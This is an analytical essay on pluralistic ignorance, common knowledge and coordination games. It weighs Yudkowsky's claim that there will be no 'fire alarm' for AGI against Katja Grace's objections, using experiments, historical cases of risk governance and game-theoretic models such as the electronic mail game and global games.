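# Pluralistic ignorance, common knowledge and what an alarm supplies

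## What the claim says and the terms it uses

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when most members of a group privately hold a view but wrongly think most of the others do not. Social scientists have used the idea for about a century to explain why groups keep up practices that few of their members like, and why a crowd can watch an emergency and do nothing. In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

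In 2017 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, combined the two ideas in the essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (announced as a new blog post in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). He argued that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially safe to leave the building, and only secondarily by giving evidence of a fire. This is the permission account of alarms. On the rival evidence account, an alarm gets people to act by raising their estimate of the danger. Yudkowsky also argued that nothing will serve as a fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across as wide a range of problems as a human can.

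Which account is right affects whether better evidence would help. It should move people who know of a danger but hold back because they doubt it. People who hold back because they doubt each other could already have all the evidence they need and still do nothing.

### From the smoke to the alarm

Yudkowsky starts from a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Seventy-five percent of the students who sat alone responded, compared with 10 percent of those who sat with two actors pretending to be indifferent. In five of eight groups of three ordinary students, nobody reported the smoke.

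He interprets these results as pluralistic ignorance. Nobody wants to look panicky about something that may be harmless, so each person acts calm while glancing at the others to see how they are reacting. Because the others are doing the same, everyone sees calm people and takes their calm as a sign of safety.

When an alarm rings, each person knows that the others have heard it too, and can get up without losing face. Yudkowsky argues that this is the alarm's main function by comparing alarms with smoke. Smoke coming from under a door is better evidence of fire than a ringing alarm; he could not recall a single alarm that had turned out to be a real fire. If people hesitated over smoke because they doubted there was a fire, they should hesitate even more over an alarm, but in his experience they don't. He concludes that they hesitate over smoke because they fear looking foolish. The essay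 depends mainly on this inference, which rests on everyday observation of how people treat alarms. Katja Grace, a researcher known for her surveys of AI experts, has since disputed whether alarms work by giving people permission to act.

The essay argues against putting off work on AI safety until AGI looks close. That plan depends on some future event after which everybody will agree that the time has come. Yudkowsky grants that there may be signs that AGI is near, but thinks people will always be able to argue about them. He points to inventors who misjudged their own work. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a fission chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw one. Feats of AI are also ambiguous evidence. When the computer Deep Blue beat Garry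 Kasparov at chess in 1997, observers learned a little about progress towards general intelligence and more about how well a machine can play chess without it. Leading researchers had also set conditions for believing AGI to be near, such as seeing how to build it with current tools or no longer finding their own work difficult. On his reading, hardly anything short of AGI would meet those conditions.

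Yudkowsky also tells a story about a conference panel where most of the well-known researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive feat that they were very confident nobody could achieve in the next two years. After a silence, he got two tentative answers. He thought the earlier agreement had been partly a performance for the audience. The story suggests that the panelists had expressed more confidence than they felt. It doesn't show whether any of them was privately worried, and the permission account requires people who are.

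Near the end, Yudkowsky offers a test for readers who feel that a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years is too uncertain to act on. They are to imagine that everyone else on Earth also put the chance at 50% and agreed on the right response. If acting suddenly feels easy, their discomfort wasn't about the probability, which hasn't changed. The test is a neat way to separate the two kinds of doubt, but it doesn't quite isolate embarrassment, because other people would also be helping in the imagined world, and that is itself a reason to act.

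### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about other people

A first-order belief is what a person thinks about the world, for example how dangerous AI is. A second-order belief is what a person thinks other people think. Pluralistic ignorance is a shared error in second-order beliefs, and it can exist whether the first-order beliefs are true or false. For example, if everyone in a group privately fears a machine but thinks the others are relaxed, the group is in pluralistic ignorance even if the machine is harmless.

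The psychologist Floyd Allport described an "illusion of universality of opinions" in 1924. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (Miller, 2023) traces the term "pluralistic ignorance" to a 1931 book by Allport and his student Daniel Katz. Katz had surveyed students at Syracuse University and found that most White fraternity members said they had no personal objection to admitting racial minorities, yet consistently voted to keep them out. They believed that most other members objected. Miller stresses that a group in this condition is confidently mistaken about its own views, rather than unsure of them.

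Miller gives two explanations for why people who are hiding their own alarm take other people's calm at face value. First, people overestimate how much their feelings show, so a frightened bystander thinks she looks more frightened than the others do. Second, even someone who sees that everybody looks equally calm may attribute her own calm to fear of embarrassment and theirs to a lack of concern, because she can feel only her own embarrassment.

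Both explanations concern people who can watch each other, as in the smoke-filled room. In a large group hardly anyone can observe the rest, and the error usually arises instead because the most visible members are unrepresentative and everybody else infers the general view from them. Miller thinks explaining both varieties with a single theory is untenable. Yudkowsky moves from one to the other without comment. His evidence comes from three students in a room, but the AI field has thousands of members, who learn about each other largely from articles, talks and panels. The difference affects the remedy too. Meeting more colleagues would correct an unrepresentative sample, but it would do little good if those colleagues were also hiding what they thought.

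### Mutual knowledge and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge in a group when each member knows it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think that she alone knows. Once a student says aloud that the instructor will be late, they all know that they all know, and the fact becomes common knowledge.

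The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of common knowledge in his book *Convention* (1969). Economists use the version from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), which proves that if two people start from the same prior probabilities, and their revised probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those revised probabilities must be equal. They can differ if the two people merely know each other's revised probabilities. In Aumann's counterexample, one person puts the chance of an event at 1/2 and the other at 1/3. Each knows the other's number, but they can go on differing because the second isn't certain that the first knows her number.

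The muddy children puzzle is the easiest way to see what the extra levels of knowledge can do. Halpern and Moses (1990) work through it in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*. Some children have mud on their foreheads. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy, then repeatedly asks whether any of them can prove that her own forehead is muddy. The children reason perfectly, tell the truth and answer at the same time.

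Suppose that only Alice and Bob are muddy. Alice sees Bob's mud, Bob sees Alice's, and any other child sees both, so before the father speaks, everyone already knows that somebody is muddy. At the first question, Alice and Bob both answer no. Alice then reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen no mud, concluded from the announcement that he was the muddy one, and answered yes. He answered no, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way about her, and at the second question they both answer yes. In general, if there are k muddy children, they first answer yes at the kth question.

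Without the announcement, they would go on answering no for ever. Alice would learn nothing from Bob's first no, because he would have given the same answer if he had seen no mud. She knew that somebody was muddy, but she didn't know that Bob knew, because she might have been clean, and then he would have seen no mud. Halpern and Moses write m for the fact that somebody is muddy, Em for "everyone knows m", E²m for "everyone knows that everyone knows m", and so on. They write Cm, common knowledge, for all the levels at once. With k muddy children, Eᵏ⁻¹m holds before the father speaks, but Eᵏm does not. His announcement adds that level and every level above it. If he had told each child privately, without the others noticing, it would have been "of no help at all".

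So publicity alone can change what people do, even when they all have the information already. But the puzzle supports the permission account less than it may seem to. The children act because the announcement and each other's answers let them work out a new fact, the state of their own foreheads. That is closer to evidence than to permission, and the children were never afraid of looking silly. They also don't strictly need common knowledge, because k levels of mutual knowledge are enough. It's unclear how many levels a person needs before she can leave a smoky room without embarrassment. Perhaps she only needs to believe that the others are worried too.

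The term "common knowledge" also fits alarms imperfectly, because nobody can know something false and most fire alarms are false. A ringing alarm usually makes it common knowledge only that the alarm is ringing. Lewis's analysis handles this fairly well. He grounded common knowledge in a public event that everyone has reason to believe has happened. The event also gives everyone reason to believe that the others believe it happened, and everyone draws the same further conclusion from it. People need grounds for each level of belief about what others believe, but they don't have to think through the endless levels. The conclusion can still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Lewis later called his own term unfortunate, because what people hold in common in this way need not be knowledge or even true.

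### Four claims in one essay

Yudkowsky's argument joins four claims that can be true or false separately:

1. People who are concerned about a danger misread each other as unconcerned.
2. An alarm moves them through its publicity, and its content does little of the work.
3. Whether each person acts depends on whether others act, or on what she expects them to think of her.
4. No comparable signal will come for AGI.

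Evidence that people misread one another does not establish that the misreading is why they fail to act. Miller observes that researchers studying pluralistic ignorance typically assign it a role in some behaviour but do not always demonstrate that role, and that they have mostly used the concept to explain unexpected results, rarely to predict results.

Dependence on others doesn't require any misreading either. Everyone in an office may know that the whole staff thinks a plan is bad, and still nobody wants to be the first to say so. Dependence can also work in the opposite direction. In *Bystander Apathy*, Yudkowsky named diffusion of responsibility as one of the two main drivers of inaction in emergencies, because everyone hopes that someone else will step up first. He leaves it out of the 2017 essay. When responsibility is diffused, learning that the whole room has noticed the smoke could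 make a person less likely to report it, because they expect someone else to. Formal models of coordination use this difference in direction to explain why a public signal outweighs a private one.

The forecast about AGI is somewhat separate from the psychology. Yudkowsky supports it mostly with the history of technology and the ambiguity of AI milestones, and those arguments would be just as strong if alarms worked purely as evidence. The record of milestones has favoured him so far. People had proposed chess, Go, the Turing test, making art and driving cars as signs that AGI was imminent, and according to the explainer *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* AI has passed all of these without wide agreement that it was. But other kinds of events could also serve as alarms. Yudkowsky himself mentions Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the computer scientist Stuart Russell openly voicing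 concern, and he allows that more may follow. Such an event could make worry about AI respectable without making the arrival date any clearer. His essay treats common knowledge that AGI is near and common knowledge that concern is acceptable almost as one thing, but the permission account seems to need only the second.

### What would tell the two accounts apart

The permission account makes three predictions that the evidence account, in its simple form, does not.

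The same message should have more effect when people receive it in public than when each receives it in private. If people acted only on how likely they thought the danger was, it wouldn't matter who else got the message. But publicity can itself be evidence of danger, because people may assume that a broadcaster or an official checked a warning before issuing it. A fair comparison therefore has to measure first-order beliefs about the danger as well as behaviour.

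Correcting second-order beliefs should change behaviour without changing first-order beliefs. If people are truthfully told that most of their colleagues share their worry, more of them should speak or act, although they have learned nothing about the danger itself. The accounts again overlap here, since a colleague's worry is some reason to worry more. If the correction didn't change behaviour, that would also be hard to interpret. Miller points out that someone who learns that most people agree with her may still fear a rebuke from the few who don't. If permission requires common knowledge, a private correction might also fail where a public one would succeed.

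Finally, a warning with nothing new in it should be able to move people if it is public enough, which applies the father's announcement to real life. The accounts probably differ most sharply on this prediction, because on the evidence account, repeating what the audience already knows should achieve nothing. But it is hard to show that the audience already knew. A warning that is familiar to specialists may be new to nearly everyone else who hears it, and then a strong public reaction would fit either account.

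## Objections: do alarms work by permission at all?

In *Beyond fire alarms*, Grace (2021) agrees with about half of what Yudkowsky wrote, but not with his account of alarms. She tentatively grants that people hide their fear and take each other's calm as reassurance, but she denies that a fire alarm ends this by making it common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. She is agnostic about whether there will be such an alarm for AGI, because she doubts that people need one. She thinks they usually respond to danger through "the normal dance of accumulating evidence and escalating discussion", in which a few people speak early and put up with the embarrassment. She concedes that this may be too slow for AI.

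### Alarms that people ignore

Fire alarms often fail to get people out of buildings. Grace describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which a smoke alarm also rings. The person sitting alone jumps up to investigate, while those sitting with actors stay put. In another film, people who hear an alarm wait for instructions, and quite a few assume somebody will lead them out if it matters. They move quickly once a person in a vest tells them to. She also cites tweets about ignored alarms, as well as the 1979 Woolworths fire in Manchester, which killed ten people. All ten were in the restaurant, where some diners reportedly wanted to finish their meals although they could see the smoke and hear the alarm.

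Most of this evidence is anecdotal. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, and the film shows only participants sitting with actors, so nobody else in the room was hiding any worry. A commenter on the essay pointed out that some of the tweets may be about drills. Another expected a room of ordinary people to respond reliably to an alarm, and someone replied with the 1968 results. If students in groups of three had each been as likely to report the smoke as lone students were, over 98% of the groups would have included someone who reported it (1 − 0.25³), but only 38% did. Those groups had smoke and no alarm, though, so the figures don't show that the commenter was wrong. The professor in the film did recall running groups of three real participants, and said that people were always slower in company than alone. The alarm may still have helped them a little.

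Grace's second argument requires only that alarms occasionally fail to make people leave. For it to be common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, everyone must be sure that everyone else thinks so. People who know that a whole room sometimes stays seated through an alarm can't be sure of that. This seems right about common knowledge in the strict sense, but it is a weaker objection to the permission account in general. An alarm could make embarrassment less likely without ruling it out, and Grace allows that real alarms may help in this way.

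It is also unclear what everyone is supposed to know. If they know only that the alarm is ringing, each person must still judge how worrying that is, and can look timid for leaving. Perhaps the alarm establishes a shared, low probability of fire. A woman who privately puts the chance at 5% might stay because her friends could think she was running from a 0.01% chance, but leave if they all agreed on 1%. Grace finds this coherent but unlikely, since hardly anybody knows how often an alarm means a fire.

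### What else an alarm could be doing

Her own guess is that alarms help mostly by alerting people who haven't noticed the fire, for example because they are asleep. She isn't confident about this, and recalls data suggesting that most people who die in fires are awake.

Authority probably explains much of why people leave, too. Grace has seen people file out mainly in schools and dormitories, where anyone who stays has to argue with the people in charge. The rule was written long before any fire, so its author didn't look frightened by writing it. The noise is also unbearable, which gives even the least worried person a reason to go. Any motive unrelated to fear should work the same way, and Grace suggests that hosts of a crowded party during the pandemic could put the drinks outside to give nervous guests an excuse to leave the room.

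An alarm can also serve as evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement. If Grace gets up because she smells smoke, her friends may think her foolish, but if an alarm rings she can point to it. This is close to permission, but unlike Yudkowsky's alarm, such evidence comes in degrees and can help one person at a time. In 2021 she thought plenty of it already existed for AI, including surveys of researchers and the fact that AI could write code.

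These alternatives weaken Yudkowsky's argument, which compares how people respond to alarms and to smoke. If people leave when an alarm sounds because of rules and noise, the comparison provides little evidence about the role of embarrassment.

### Dangers that people took up gradually

Grace looks for an alarm in the history of six dangers and doesn't find a clear one. People have called many things alarms about climate change, from Californian wildfires to Greta Thunberg's speeches, but she knows of no single event that made concern the expected attitude on the political left. For the ozone layer, the nearest thing was a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, which seems to have led to national bans on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of damaging it, but smaller groups were already worried by then. Concern about recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material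 from different organisms, grew from a few scientists, while others opposed them to the end. Covid brought waves of concern but never near-universal agreement.

Hiroshima is her best candidate, yet Japan had not surrendered three days later, and she isn't sure what the equivalent of evacuating would have been. Her sixth case is AI. She sees no alarm there, but notes that machine-learning researchers in her survey gave a median chance of about 5% to extremely bad outcomes such as human extinction. A commenter replied that giving a 5% chance isn't the same as agreeing that the risk is serious. The correction is fair, because she uses the case to show that people are concerned, and the survey result is a probability estimate.

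She offers all this tentatively and says she knows little about several of the cases. The cases show that concern can spread without one decisive moment, but they are weaker evidence that the gradual process works well, because dangers that people discussed and then dropped are much less likely to come to mind.

One of Grace's everyday examples gives some support to both her view and Yudkowsky's. She and her colleagues heard a very loud bang in a foreign city. They joked about bombs and changed the subject, while she stayed worried and secretly looked it up on her phone. Grace thinks the jokes were a way of testing the group's concern, which would have risen if anybody had answered seriously. But she hid her worry from the group, as Yudkowsky would have predicted.

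### Fear shame and its rivals

Under Grace's fear shame hypothesis, people are less cautious in public because they expect others to judge them for being afraid. She finds it plausible because she has felt embarrassed to wear a heavy-duty respirator where nobody else did. The experiments support it less clearly. Students who ignored the smoke said they had taken it for something harmless, such as steam or air-conditioning vapour. In an earlier experiment by Darley and Latané, people who heard someone having a seizure in another room were less likely to help if they thought four others could hear it too, even though those others couldn't see them.

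She also lists many actions that feel hard in company but wouldn't reveal fear, such as wearing a cape, being the first to dance, or leaving a room because hundred-dollar bills are falling past the window. So perhaps being watched inhibits people generally, not only when they might reveal fear. She calls people hampered in this way "groupstruck". Her possible explanations for inaction in groups imply different cures, most of which she leaves the reader to work out.

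| Why people in a group might hold back | What should end the inaction |
|---|---|
| They don't want to look frightened (fear shame) | An excuse that reveals no fear, or a sign that fear is respectable |
| The group pools more information, and its calm is honest evidence | New evidence of danger; permission alone would do nothing |
| People alone overreact, and company steadies them | New evidence of danger; removing the shame would bring needless panic |
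| Others may think badly of them for anything unusual | Privacy, or enough people acting that it looks normal |
| They like to do what others do | Seeing others move, whatever those others believe |
| Leaving looks like a bid to lead the group | A way of leaving that disclaims leadership, or a person of high standing going first |
| Leaving implies that the others are wrong | Learning that the others agree |
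| They don't want to make a scene | Somebody else taking responsibility for making one |

Grace proposes a way to test whether people stay because they fear looking frightened or because leaving looks like a bid to lead, and so a claim to status. Suppose someone announces, "I'm just going to go outside because I'm an unreasonably cautious person". This should make leaving harder if people fear looking frightened, but easier if they are avoiding a claim to status. Grace's intuition is that it would make leaving easier.

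Some public signal would still help under most of the social explanations, so a broad version of the permission account could still be right even if the fear shame explanation were wrong. But the signal would need different content. Telling everyone that the others are worried should help people who fear contradicting the group. It may not help conformists, who need to see somebody leave.

She guesses that social pressure does somewhat more to discourage fear than to encourage it, and that once a few people have walked out, joining them also becomes a way of conforming.

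### Do people coordinate early without a public signal?

The most substantial reply in the comments accepted that most dangers come without an alarm and argued that this is the problem. Devices that create common knowledge are hard to set up, so usually nobody does and people fail to act together in time. The commenter saw remarkably little evidence of people coordinating ahead of a danger without such a device, and offered Covid, Chernobyl, the Challenger disaster and global warming as counterexamples to Grace.

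Those failures don't establish much, because each could have other causes, such as cost or ignorance. Global warming is an especially weak example because almost everybody has heard other people worry about it, so it shows little about what happens when concern stays hidden.

The successes are more informative. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, had already studied how biologists handled recombinant DNA. In 1972 Paul Berg gave up a plan to put DNA from a cancer-causing virus into gut bacteria, after a colleague raised concerns and he discussed them with others. The next year, scientists at a conference voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the organisers made their letter public. In July 1974 a committee under Berg called for a voluntary moratorium on some experiments. Everyone observed it, including those who disagreed, until a conference at Asilomar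 in February 1975 replaced it with safety guidelines. The biologists acted before any harm occurred, but they used a vote, a public letter and a public moratorium, from which everyone in a small field could learn what the others expected. They also hoped to avoid government regulation. The experiments were already possible, so the case is weak evidence about dangers decades away.

Such cases are rare. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* lists only six past efforts that look somewhat similar to AI development, including Asilomar.

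The ozone treaty is harder to interpret. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Richard Benedick (2005), the chief US negotiator, told the US Senate that governments agreed to control CFCs in 1987 based on unproven theories. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, and most scientists considered the hole over Antarctica an anomaly. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives the hole a bigger role, as the discovery that spurred governments to adopt binding controls. Either way, governments had something public to coordinate around. Benedick calls an accepted common body of data the "prerequisite" for a deal, and about 150 scientists from various countries had spent more than a year on a joint assessment. But an assessment that all sides accept is evidence as well as common knowledge, so the treaty fits both accounts.

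The physicist Leo Szilárd is the best counterexample to the reply. He is behind three of the four entries in AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). In 1939 and 1940 he and his collaborators used conversations and letters to persuade key physicists and journal editors to keep sensitive work on nuclear fission out of print. They wanted to avoid helping Germany build a bomb, and a public alarm would have defeated that purpose. But evidence mattered here too. Szilárd had anticipated nuclear explosives by 1934, and most other scientists took little interest for at least five years. The discovery of fission came in late 1938.

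Warnings about mirror bacteria allow a rough before-and-after comparison in a more recent case. These bacteria would be built from mirror images of the molecules that living things use, and they might evade immune systems. *Danger in the mirror* (Ireland, 2026) reports that scientists warned about mirror organisms in 1992, yet the US National Science Foundation still awarded $4 million for work towards mirror cells in 2019. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes) reports that the funder Open Philanthropy began paying for research that covered the risks that same year. An international group issued a joint public warning at the end of 2024. Its members, some of whom had once worked towards mirror life themselves, don't believe that anyone is now trying to make mirror bacteria. Several US funders have refused to support such work, though there is no formal moratorium.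 The later warning was more public, but it also came with a detailed technical report, and the technology was by then perhaps 10 to 30 years away rather than a remote idea.

I think the fairest reading gives the reply half of what it wants.

Where a whole field acted early, its members usually had some public device for showing each other their views. But worried people made those devices themselves, often after private conversations of the kind Grace describes, so a field can act early without a ready-made alarm. Grace makes a similar point about real fire alarms, which work only because somebody built them and taught everyone what they mean.

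### When other people's worry is evidence

Permission and evidence are harder to separate than either side of this dispute suggests. A trusted alarm is evidence of fire, and so is a colleague who leaves. Grace notes that the first person out has bet her reputation on there being a fire. The others then have reason to think a fire is more likely and to expect less embarrassment if they follow.

Suppose a researcher gives a 20% chance that some danger from AI is serious, and then learns that 70% of her informed colleagues, seven out of ten, are worried. Suppose also that an informed person would worry with probability 0.7 if the danger were serious and 0.4 if it weren't, and that the ten made up their minds independently. What she has learned is then more probable if the danger is serious, by a factor of

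(0.7 / 0.4)⁷ × (0.3 / 0.6)³ ≈ 6.3.

Her odds were 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying them by 6.3 gives about 1.57, or a probability of 61%. Her estimate has tripled, although she has learned nothing directly about AI and may not care what her colleagues think of her.

Pluralistic ignorance makes the change bigger. If she had believed that only three of the ten were worried, and had taken the others' apparent calm as real, the same calculation would have given about 1%. Learning the truth would raise that to 61%. An experimenter who corrects people's second-order beliefs and then sees them act therefore can't assume that permission caused them to act.

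The result depends heavily on the colleagues forming their opinions independently. If the seven who are worried all copied one person and the other three copied another, she has heard only two independent opinions, and her estimate falls to 18%. If people in her field would worry as often about something harmless as about something harmful, their worry should not change her original estimate.

The two accounts still differ in some situations. Permission should matter only in company, whereas evidence should change what people do even when nobody is watching. Permission can also come from people who know nothing about the danger. If housemates promise not to laugh at someone for checking the kitchen, their promise makes it easier to check but is not evidence of a fire.

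### False alarms

If an alarm moves people because it is public, and its content hardly matters, a false alarm should work as well as a true one. Grace accepts this for alarms backed by authority. A university could order all its researchers to work on AI risk from time to time, but she sees no reason to expect it to time these orders better than a random person would. She also suggests building an alarm around a measure of risk that "needn't be accurate at all". She argues in passing that random caution may be better than constant undercaution.

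Whether an alarm justifies leaving depends on how the loss from leaving compares with the loss from staying through a real fire. If these are c and L, leaving is worthwhile when the chance of fire is above c/L. At a 1% chance, people should leave if a fire would be more than a hundred times as bad as an evacuation, which it easily is when evacuating means a few minutes in a car park. For a halt to a line of research, the losses from halting and from ignoring a real danger may both be large, and people will dispute them, so it matters much more how often the alarm is wrong.

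Grace found that the dangers feared at Asilomar turned out to be close to non-existent. The moratorium delayed promising research, and James Watson, who had signed the call for it, soon changed his mind. The scientists may still have been right to be careful, since a small chance of catastrophe can justify precautions. They also relaxed the rules as they learned more, and laboratories became safer in general. Nobody yet knows whether the dangers feared from mirror life are real. In Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*, the molecular biologist Andrew Ellington argues that mirror bacteria would compete badly with ordinary ones, and doubts the case for raising an alarm so far ahead of any threat.

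Permission to voice worry does less harm if sceptics can speak freely too. The group then finds out what its members think, and someone will probably object to a false alarm. If worry becomes respectable but people are embarrassed to seem calm, the group has only swapped one bias for another, and repeated talk of a danger may make it seem likelier (an availability cascade). Grace thinks something similar happens when a fear becomes a sign of belonging to a political side, and its members are embarrassed to express it too quietly. Their stated worry is then poor evidence, because they would have voiced it whether or not the danger was real.

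## Theory: why a public signal outweighs a private one

In the muddy children puzzle, a few levels of mutual knowledge can substitute for common knowledge, but in some coordination problems no finite number of levels is enough. These problems are closer to the situation Yudkowsky describes, because in both, acting alone leaves a person worse off.

Two colleagues can each report a problem to management or keep quiet. If the problem is real and both report it, each gains 1. Someone who reports alone, or reports a problem that doesn't exist, loses 2. Someone who keeps quiet gains and loses nothing. When it is common knowledge that the problem is real, this game has two equilibria, meaning combinations of choices where neither person would gain by changing only their own choice. In one, both report, and in the other, both keep quiet.

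### A hundred e-mails

In *The Electronic Mail Game*, Rubinstein (1989) asked what happens when two players have almost common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* calls the players Lizzi and Joanna. In terms of the example above, there is a real problem with probability 0.49, and only Lizzi learns whether there is one. If there is, her computer automatically e-mails Joanna's, which automatically confirms. Lizzi's computer then confirms the confirmation, and the exchange continues until a message goes missing. Suppose each message has a 1% chance of going missing, and each woman can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

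1. If there is no problem, Lizzi keeps quiet.
2. Suppose Joanna receives nothing. Either there is no problem (probability 0.51), or there is one and the first e-mail went missing (0.49 × 0.01 = 0.0049). The chance of a problem is below 1%, so she keeps quiet.
3. Suppose Lizzi's computer has sent one e-mail and received no confirmation. Either the e-mail went missing (0.01) or the confirmation did (0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099). The first is slightly more likely, at 50.25%, and in that case Joanna is keeping quiet. By reporting, Lizzi can expect at best 0.4975 × 1 − 0.5025 × 2, or about −0.51. She keeps quiet, although she knows the problem is real.
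4. Suppose Joanna has received one e-mail and her confirmation has gone unanswered. By the same arithmetic, Lizzi probably never got the confirmation and is keeping quiet for the reason in step 3. So Joanna keeps quiet too.

The same argument applies to every further message. When there is a problem, the computers send 100 messages on average, and the women still do nothing.

They would do better with a single e-mail and no confirmations, because each confirmation adds something new for one of them to be unsure about. Lizzi could report whenever her computer sent the e-mail and Joanna whenever she received it, and Lizzi's expected payoff would be 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97.

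The result depends on the payoffs. If the penalty for reporting alone were only 0.5, Lizzi could sensibly report after one unanswered e-mail, because a roughly even chance that her colleague would report too would be good enough. The result also assumes that people reason flawlessly through dozens of steps, which they rarely do. Someone who just assumes that her colleague will report after ten confirmations will report after eleven or twelve herself. So the game is best read as showing that private confirmation can fail even when everyone knows the facts.

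*Faulty Communication*, a later paper on variations of the game, extends the result to more realistic timing of messages and to larger groups whose members meet in public but never all together. The second case is much like an ordinary organisation. A round of team meetings could leave every employee aware of a worry, and aware that her own team shares it, without making the worry common knowledge as a meeting of the whole staff would.

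### Global games

A global game is a coordination game in which each player sees the true situation with a small private error. Carlsson and van Damme (1993) introduced the idea in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*. *Global Games*, a survey of the field by Morris and Shin (2000), begins with their example of two people deciding whether to invest. If both invest, each gets θ. Someone who invests alone gets θ − 1, and someone who stays out gets 0. If θ is common knowledge and lies between 0 and 1, there are again two equilibria, and the theory gives no reason to expect one over the other.

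A small private error in each person's signal of θ removes one of the two equilibria. Anyone whose signal is below 0 stays out, whatever she expects the other person to do. Someone whose signal is just above 0 thinks the other person's signal is about equally likely to be lower or higher than hers. He may well stay out, and she would gain almost nothing even if he invested, so she stays out too. That makes investing too risky for someone with a slightly higher signal, and the argument repeats for higher signals. The same reasoning works downwards from people whose signals are above 1, who invest regardless. The two chains of reasoning meet at 1/2, so each person invests if her signal is above 1/2 and stays out if it is below, however small the error is.

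Carlsson and van Damme proved that this holds in general for games with two players and two actions. As the error shrinks, the players end up in the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric game, this means they choose whichever action does better against someone equally likely to do either. The outcome can be bad. If θ is 0.3, both people can be practically certain that investing together would earn them 0.3 each, yet neither invests.

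Morris and Shin show that a much cruder procedure gives the same answer without the demanding reasoning Lizzi and Joanna needed, even with many players. Each person estimates θ, assumes that the share of others who will act is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, and does whatever is best on that assumption. The prediction therefore requires people to be thoroughly unsure what the rest will do, but not to think through long chains of beliefs about beliefs.

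### Staff deciding whether to speak out

Morris and Shin's best-known application, from 1998, concerns speculators who can break a fixed exchange rate if enough of them sell the currency at once. The same structure fits employees deciding whether to speak out about a danger at their company. Each person who speaks loses c, perhaps in standing or a job, whether or not the effort succeeds. If it succeeds, each of them also gains b, which is larger than c. Success requires at least a share θ of the staff to speak. People who keep quiet get nothing either way.

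If everyone knew θ exactly, and knew that the others did, everybody speaking and nobody speaking would both be equilibria for any θ between 0 and 1. Suppose instead that each employee has her own fairly accurate estimate of θ, and that there is little public information about it. The outcome then follows in a few steps:

1. People who think that a small share is enough will speak, and people who think that a large share is necessary won't. Somewhere between them is an employee who is exactly undecided.
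2. Her colleagues speak if their estimates of θ are lower than hers. She has no idea where her estimate ranks among theirs, so from her point of view the share who will speak is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.
3. The chance that this share is at least θ is therefore 1 − θ.
4. Speaking gives her b(1 − θ) on average and costs her c. She is undecided when these are equal, which happens at θ = 1 − c/b.

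If the true θ is below 1 − c/b, nearly everyone's estimate is below the cutoff, nearly everyone speaks, and the effort succeeds. If θ is above it, hardly anyone speaks. (Morris and Shin's 1998 paper misstated the condition for currency attacks, and Frank Heinemann corrected it in 2000.)

With c = 0.6 and b = 1, the effort fails whenever it needs more than 40% of the staff. If it needs half, all the employees keep quiet, even though each has good evidence that half would be enough and each would come out 0.4 ahead if they all spoke.

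Doubt about what the others will do holds each employee back, even if she knows that they are worried, so a survey revealing widespread concern might not change anything. Lowering the cost of speaking could help. If c were 0.45 instead of 0.6, the effort would succeed with any requirement up to 55%. The lower cost works largely by changing what employees expect of each other, since speaking together was already worthwhile at the higher cost.

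The threshold describes a decision made once. *Dynamic Global Games of Regime Change* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2007) models people who can act in many periods and learn as they go. In the model, the underlying situation may predict whether the status quo eventually falls, but not when or after how many attempts. Quiet periods can also alternate with periods in which a large attack is possible, even when the underlying situation stays the same. A long silence among staff is therefore weak evidence about what they will do next year.

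### What precise public information does

The clean threshold disappears when public information is accurate enough. If the company published a reliable figure for θ, its value would again be close to common knowledge among the staff, and both equilibria would return. At θ = 0.5, where failure was certain with only private information, success would become possible but not certain, because everybody keeping quiet would still be an equilibrium.

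Morris and Shin work out the boundary for the investment game. Suppose that the errors are normally distributed, with standard deviation σ for the private signal and τ for public information. There is a single equilibrium, whatever the public information happens to suggest, when

(σ² / τ⁴) × (σ² + τ²) / (σ² + 2τ²) ≤ 2π ≈ 6.28.

If τ is 0.2 and σ is 0.1, the left side is about 3.5 and the equilibrium is unique. If σ is also 0.2, the left side is about 16.7 and there can be several equilibria. As public information improves, private information has to improve much faster for the equilibrium to stay unique.

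Even where there is only one equilibrium, public news has an outsized effect, which Morris and Shin measure with the "publicity multiplier". With τ = 0.2 and σ = 0.1 again, the private signal is four times as precise as the public one. If people cared only about θ, a private signal that was better by 0.0025 would offset a public signal that was worse by 0.01. In equilibrium, an investor who is indifferent at θ = 0.5 needs her private signal to be better by about 0.039, more than fifteen times as much. Bad public news lowers her estimate of θ only a little, but she also knows that everyone else has seen it.

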